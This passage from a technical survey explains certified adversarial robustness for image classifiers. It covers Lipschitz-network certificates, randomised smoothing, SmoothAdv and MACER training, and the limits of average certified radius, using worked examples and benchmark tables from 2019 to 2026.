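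The second link can also fail because the certified radii of inputs from different classes limit each other. If two such inputs are 1 apart, their radii cannot add up to more than 1, so once the sum reaches 1, a training step can enlarge one radius only by shrinking the other. Lai and colleagues prove that the limited capacity of Lipschitz networks makes it hard to give all training inputs a large margin. Their loss function gives less weight to images that already have a large margin and more to the rest.

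### What an adversarial step guarantees

An adversarial training step raises the smallest logit margin in the perturbation set. The certificate uses the clean logit margin, which may still fall because the smallest margin is only a lower bound on it.

A two-class network with logits $\pm\frac{1}{2}(c + ax)$ shows the difference. Its logit margin is $c + ax$, and its Lipschitz constant is $|a|/\sqrt 2$, which is at most 1 when $|a| \le \sqrt 2$. Let $x = 1.5$, $(a, c) = (1, 2)$ and $\varepsilon = 3$. The worst perturbation moves the input to $-1.5$, where a step of size 0.1 on the margin loss gives $(a, c) = (0.85, 2.1)$.

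| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case logit margin | 0.5 | 0.825 |
| Boundary distance | 3.5 | 3.97 |
| Clean logit margin | 3.5 | 3.375 |
| Certified radius, using $K = 1$ | 2.47 | 2.39 |

The adversarial training step makes the network more robust by reducing its slope, but this doesn't improve a certificate calculated from the maximum slope permitted by the Lipschitz bound.

In a network with $K = 1$, the clean margin is at most $\sqrt 2\varepsilon$ above the worst-case margin. If a training step raises the worst-case margin, it therefore can't lower the clean margin by as much as $\sqrt 2\varepsilon$, or the certified radius by as much as $\varepsilon$. If an input's radius is already below $\varepsilon$, this bound doesn't guarantee that any of it will remain after the step.

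If the logit margin fell at the full rate of $\sqrt 2$ all the way to the edge of the perturbation set, the worst-case margin would be exactly $m(x) - \sqrt 2\varepsilon$ and would rise by the same amount as $m(x)$. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to come close to this ideal, in which the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. Most Lipschitz networks are trained on unaltered images with a loss that penalizes margins below about $\sqrt 2\varepsilon$, so their training doesn't require an adversarial attack.

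### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The figures in the table are percentages of test images and come from Hu and colleagues. BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues, and BRO refers to their layers in another comparison. AOL is an almost-orthogonal design from 2022. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

| Training data | Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
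|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | BRO | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt, 512M parameters | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
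| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256M parameters | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. With a Euclidean length of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each. The $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 from earlier sections allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the accuracies are not comparable with those for IBP training. De Palma calls Lipschitz methods for the $\ell_\infty$ norm the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ahead of the ReLU networks compared in the previous section.

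Certified accuracy at large radii trades off against clean accuracy. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, but it certifies more images at radius 108/255 than any other network there trained without generated images. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. When trained with generated images, the larger network reached 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius.

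The conflict is more severe on ImageNet. A LipNeXt network with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained the same architecture for a radius of 1, clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%.

All such figures depend on $K$ being a true upper bound. If a program underestimates $K$, the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues report that a formal check of the reference program for Leino and colleagues' method revealed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of digit images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

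Networks that fix $K$ by design can have similar problems. Some compute their orthogonal matrices with a truncated series, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layers may exceed the limit. LipNeXt also truncates a series, trains in low-precision arithmetic, and restores exact orthogonality only once per epoch. A higher logit margin therefore means a larger certified radius only up to numerical error.

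### Lipschitz and smooth

A Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a function's value changes, whereas smoothness means that its gradient changes at a bounded rate. The function $|x|$ is Lipschitz because its value never changes by more than 1 per unit of input, but it isn't smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The function $x^2$ is smooth because its slope changes at a constant rate, but it isn't Lipschitz because that slope grows without limit.

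ReLU networks have kinks, as $|x|$ does, so the certificate of Sinha and colleagues does not cover them. Kinks don't affect the Lipschitz certificate, because its proof never uses a gradient. LipNeXt, for example, applies the absolute value as an activation function to some of the features in each layer.

Lipschitz networks tend to avoid ReLUs because a ReLU discards negative values and so shrinks differences between inputs. Many of these networks instead sort pairs of values, which preserves each pair's length as a vector. Sorting also has kinks, so kinks are not the reason for avoiding ReLUs. Leino and colleagues found that sorting substantially raised certified accuracy.

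Smoothness is not enough for certification. Attention layers, the core of transformer networks, are smooth, but their slope has no upper limit because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. However, adding random noise to the input can give even a network without a usable constant a Lipschitz bound.

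## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces each prediction of a classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the input. The original classifier $f$, usually a neural network, is then called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ predicts most often when Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every pixel:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

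Let $p(x)$ be the probability that $f$ predicts the true class under this noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if $p(x)$ is above one half, no perturbation of Euclidean length less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$$

changes the prediction of $g$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius is 0.42 for $p = 0.8$ and 0.64 for $p = 0.9$. The certificate covers only the vote, so a single evaluation of $f$ on an altered image may still be wrong.

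### The worst base classifier

The radius depends only on $p(x)$, so the proof has to cover every base classifier that has this probability at $x$. If an adversary shifts the input by $\delta$, noisy copies far ahead in the direction of $\delta$ become more likely and those far behind become less likely. The true class's probability therefore falls most for the base classifier that predicts that class only on the points farthest behind. The decision boundary of this classifier is a flat surface perpendicular to $\delta$.

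Along $\delta$, the noise is a one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the true class to have probability $p(x)$, the surface must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ ahead of $x$. The shift uses up $\|\delta\|$ of this distance, so

$$p(x + \delta) \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and the right side exceeds one half exactly when $\|\delta\| < R$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.2 leaves at least 67% of the votes for the true class.

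$R$ is the largest radius that $p(x)$ alone can certify, because the worst-case classifier in this proof fails just beyond $R$. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change any predictions, and $R$ is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

With more than two classes, using the runner-up's probability $p_B$ gives a larger radius, $\frac{\sigma}{2}(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B))$. The simpler formula replaces $p_B$ with its upper limit, $1 - p$. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simpler formula certifies no radius once $p$ is one half or less, while the formula with $p_B$ still can. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the formula with $p_B$ certifies a radius of 0.18.

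Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a second proof, showing that the function $r(x) = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore provides the same kind of guarantee as a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, without restricting the weights. Any training step that raises $p$ at the unaltered input enlarges that input's certified radius.

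### SmoothAdv

An adversarial training step instead uses an altered input. SmoothAdv, a method by Salman and colleagues, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. The attack needs a gradient, but counting votes from a classifier that returns only labels doesn't provide a usable one. SmoothAdv therefore attacks a soft version, $G(x) = \mathbb{E}[F(x + \eta)]$, where $F$ is the vector of class probabilities that the base network computes.

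1. Draw $m$ noise vectors $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$, with $m$ between 1 and 8.
2. Run a few steps of PGD, or of a similar attack, to find an input $\hat x$ within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that maximises
$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m F_y(\hat x + \eta_i)\Big).$$
The noise vectors stay the same throughout the attack.
3. Add the same noise vectors to $\hat x$ and update the base network by gradient descent on the cross-entropy of these $m$ noisy copies.

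After training, Cohen and colleagues' procedure certifies the smoothed hard classifier. It selects the class predicted most often for 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses 100,000 new copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it as $p$ in the radius formula. Otherwise it abstains.

Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy was noticeably lower when they attacked the base network during training instead of the smoothed classifier, whether or not they added noise to the resulting examples.

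### A better worst case and a smaller radius

Suppose for now that a SmoothAdv step achieves its aim and raises the lowest value of $p$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the input. Let $r_{\min}$ be the corresponding lowest value of $r$. Since $r$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance,

$$r_{\min} \le r(x) \le r_{\min} + \varepsilon.$$

The adversarial training step therefore raises only a lower bound on the certified radius, as it does when the Lipschitz constant is fixed. The radius itself may fall by almost $\varepsilon$.

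A base classifier with one feature shows how this can happen. Let it predict the true class wherever

$$-1 + 5t < x < 0.5 + t,$$

where $t$ is its only parameter and starts at 0. The unaltered input is $x = 0$, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$. The worst perturbation is $\delta = 0.25$, towards the nearer edge of the interval. At that point $p$ increases with $t$, so an adversarial training step increases $t$. The table shows a step to $t = 0.05$.

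| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ at the worst perturbation | 0.685 | 0.703 |
| Boundary distance of the smoothed classifier | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| $p$ at the unaltered input | 0.819 | 0.798 |
| Certified radius | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The step moves the right edge out by 0.05 and the left edge in by 0.25. Noise around the attacked input rarely reaches the left edge, so the step clearly helps there. Noise around the unaltered input reaches the left edge more often, so $p$ falls. A smaller step would also shrink the radius. The example uses exact votes and the exact worst perturbation, so only the fourth link fails. It fails even though the certificate is the best possible given $p(x)$.

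### Soft votes and few noise samples

SmoothAdv also departs from this idealised step in several ways. For example, it trains on probabilities, but the certified radius depends on votes. Suppose there are two classes, and the base network gives the true class a probability of 0.55 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0.05 on the rest. The average probability is 0.45, but the true class wins 80% of the votes. If a training step changes these probabilities to 0.95 on 60% of the copies and 0.3 on the rest, the average rises to 0.69 and the cross-entropy falls. But the true class's share of the votes drops to 60%, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius shrinks from 0.42 to 0.13.

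Multiplying the logits by a large constant brings the soft votes closer to hard ones. Salman and colleagues expect this to make the attack's objective more accurate but harder to optimise.

The attack and the update also use different losses. The attack maximises the negative logarithm of an average probability, whereas the update in Salman and colleagues' pseudocode minimises an average of negative logarithms. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, so the update lowers an upper bound on the attack's loss. If the probabilities for two noisy copies change from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.6 and 0.1, the update's loss falls from 2.36 to 1.41, but the attack's loss rises from 0.79 to 1.05.

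Using few noise samples also biases the attack's estimates of the loss and its gradient. If $F_y$ is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, the soft classifier's true loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, but a single-sample estimate averages 1.20. With one sample, SmoothAdv's attack on trained networks was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. The attack improved up to about 128 samples, far more than training uses. Networks trained with more samples tended to have higher certified accuracy.

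Averaging $\eta\, F_y(x + \eta)/\sigma^2$ over samples of the noise $\eta$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $G_y$ without differentiating the network. Salman and colleagues found that this estimate gave a weak attack, probably because the estimates vary too much.

### What sampling can certify

Even if a step raises $p$, the measured certificate may not register it. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the best lower bound on $p$ at failure probability $\alpha$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$. This caps the radius at

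$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}),$$

which is about $3.8\sigma$ for $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no image can have a certified radius above 1.9, even if the base classifier returns the same label everywhere. More samples help very slowly, and a radius of $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million.

Below the cap, sampling error makes the computed radius imprecise. At $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius computed from 100,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.003, so certifying an unchanged network twice gives slightly different radii. One training step may well change the radius by less than the standard error.

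The certificate can also be wrong. For each image, the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large, which means up to ten images on average in a test set of 10,000. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical and prefer deterministic Lipschitz certificates. Certification is also slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At the CIFAR-10 rate, certifying a batch of 128 images after a training step would take 32 minutes, so a program could not realistically reject every step that shrinks a radius.

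Prediction is much faster than certification because it only has to identify the most likely class. With 100 noisy copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image to a point where two classes are nearly tied.

### SmoothAdv against plain noise training

Cohen and colleagues trained their base networks on images with random noise and no adversary. SmoothAdv gives larger certified radii, even though Cohen and colleagues' method trains the network on noisy copies of the unaltered input, and the network's votes on such copies determine the certificate. The table gives Salman and colleagues' figures for the share of CIFAR-10 test images certified at each Euclidean radius.

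| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at radius 3.5. Part of the gain comes from choosing the best of many trained networks. For CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues tried up to 640 settings, far more than Cohen and colleagues, and reported the network that did best on the test images at each radius.

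The rest probably comes from where each method's gradient is large. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 enlarges the radius by $0.76\sigma$, more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 does, but it lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.01, so noise training has little gradient towards the higher value. Adversarial training uses attacked inputs, where the loss is still high. Lowering the loss there usually raises $p$ at the unaltered input too, though the interval example shows that it need not.

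Training SmoothAdv with a larger perturbation size $\varepsilon$ led to fewer certified images at small radii and more at large ones.

### Training on the radius itself

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, drop the attack and train on the certified radius. A radius computed from vote counts has no useful gradient, since a small change in the weights usually changes no votes. They replace the votes with average probabilities, as SmoothAdv does, and prove that the resulting soft radius,

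$$R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(G_y(x)) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{j \ne y} G_j(x)\big)\Big),$$

is a valid certificate for the soft smoothed classifier. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ grows without limit near 0 and 1, so maximising this radius directly would make the gradients explode. MACER therefore minimises the cross-entropy of $G$ plus a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; 4\sigma - R_{\text{soft}}\big)$$

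for every image that $G$ classifies correctly. The penalty stops at $4\sigma$, just above the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify.

A small enough step on the penalty enlarges the soft radius when the step uses one input and exact averages, because it follows the gradient of that radius. This guarantee does not extend to the radius from hard votes. In practice, MACER meets neither condition, because it estimates the averages from 16 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, and its steps combine the penalties of a whole batch.

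On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, Zhai and colleagues certified 71% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 67% for SmoothAdv, but only 43% at radius 0.75, compared with 47%. Their method took 62 hours to train on CIFAR-10 and 118 on ImageNet, while SmoothAdv took 83 and 193. Plain noise training on CIFAR-10 took 1.3 hours.

### Gains on some images, losses on others

Zhai and colleagues rank methods by their average certified radius over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. MACER had a higher average than SmoothAdv at every noise level. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found the reverse order at all three noise levels they tested, although the gaps were small. Their results for CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$ are below. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that uses different losses for easy and hard images.

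| Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |
| Easy images favoured | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 0.760 |

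At least 3.4% of the test images have a certified radius after noise training but no certified radius after SmoothAdv. At $\sigma = 0.25$, at least 7.9% do. Adversarial training enlarged the average radius but removed the certificates of some images. These comparisons use only finished networks, so they do not show which training steps caused these losses.

Sun and colleagues trace the pattern to how much weight each method gives to easy images, those with $p$ above one half. In noise training, the average gradient of an easy image was 0.45 times as long as that of a hard one. The ratio was 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS.

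A method built to test this explanation deliberately favours easy images (the last row). After a warm-up, it discards training images with low $p$, samples images with large radii more often, and trains on adversarially chosen noise. It had the highest average radius of all the methods.

A useless classifier can even have a higher average radius than a good one. If a dataset has two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$, a classifier that always predicts the first class gets a radius of 3.8 on half the inputs, for an average of 1.9. A classifier with $p = 0.9$ on every input averages less than 1.3. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p$ instead.

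### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often leaves the base network's training unchanged and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, to clean up each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) builds on this approach and addresses another limitation, the use of a single noise level $\sigma$ for all images. A small $\sigma$ caps the radius, while a large one lowers $p$ on images that need fine detail.

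One method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ for each image. The certificate remains valid as long as that choice is the same everywhere within the certified radius, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of $\sigma$ is stable and the radius within which the label is stable. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up.

On CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% in certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 over earlier methods with input-dependent noise. On ImageNet, the gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than it does with a single noise level.

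*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling by passing the noise distribution through a linear approximation of the network around each input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and almost ten times faster certification. A linear approximation can misestimate how often a strongly curved network predicts each class under noise, so the certificate's reliability depends on how well the method accounts for that error.

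Smoothing still compares well with deterministic certificates at large Euclidean radii. In Sun and colleagues' 2024 comparison, SmoothAdv has a certified accuracy of 43.3% on ImageNet at radius 1, using a 50-layer network from 2019. That is almost twice LipNeXt's certified accuracy when trained for that radius, though LipNeXt's certificates do not depend on random sampling.

Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, how smoothing compares with IBP-based training depends on $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 0.435, and Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at that radius. This exceeds the certified accuracies of the ReLU networks trained on IBP-based losses, but it is the best result from all their networks, some of which used additional training data. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and their best network certified about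 25% of images, compared with 35% for IBP training.

### Smooth in the input, not in the parameters

Averaging over Gaussian noise makes $p(x)$ infinitely differentiable in the input, even if the base classifier jumps from one label to another. But a training step changes the parameters, which the noise does not act on.

Take a base classifier with one feature that predicts the true class when $b + wx > 0$. At $x = 0$,

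$$p = \Phi\Big(\frac{b}{|w|\sigma}\Big).$$

With $w = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, moving $b$ from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ raises $p$ from 0.02 to 0.98. This rise gets steeper as $w$ shrinks and becomes a jump at $w = 0$. No fixed learning rate is safe for all parameters, because the slope of $p$ in $b$ has no upper limit.

Soft votes avoid the jump but can keep a kink. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights are all zero, it outputs $\mathrm{relu}(b)$ on every noisy copy of the input, where $b$ is its bias. The average is then also $\mathrm{relu}(b)$, which has a kink at $b = 0$.

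Several perturbations can still tie for worst, for example when the base classifier predicts the true class on an interval centred on the input. Ruling out ties requires a strong enough penalty on the perturbation, as in the distributional certificates for smoothed classifiers.

Even the smoothness in the input holds only for the exact average over the noise. SmoothAdv averages over at most eight noise vectors and keeps them fixed during each attack, so for a ReLU network, the function the attack maximises still has the kinks from every noisy copy of the input.
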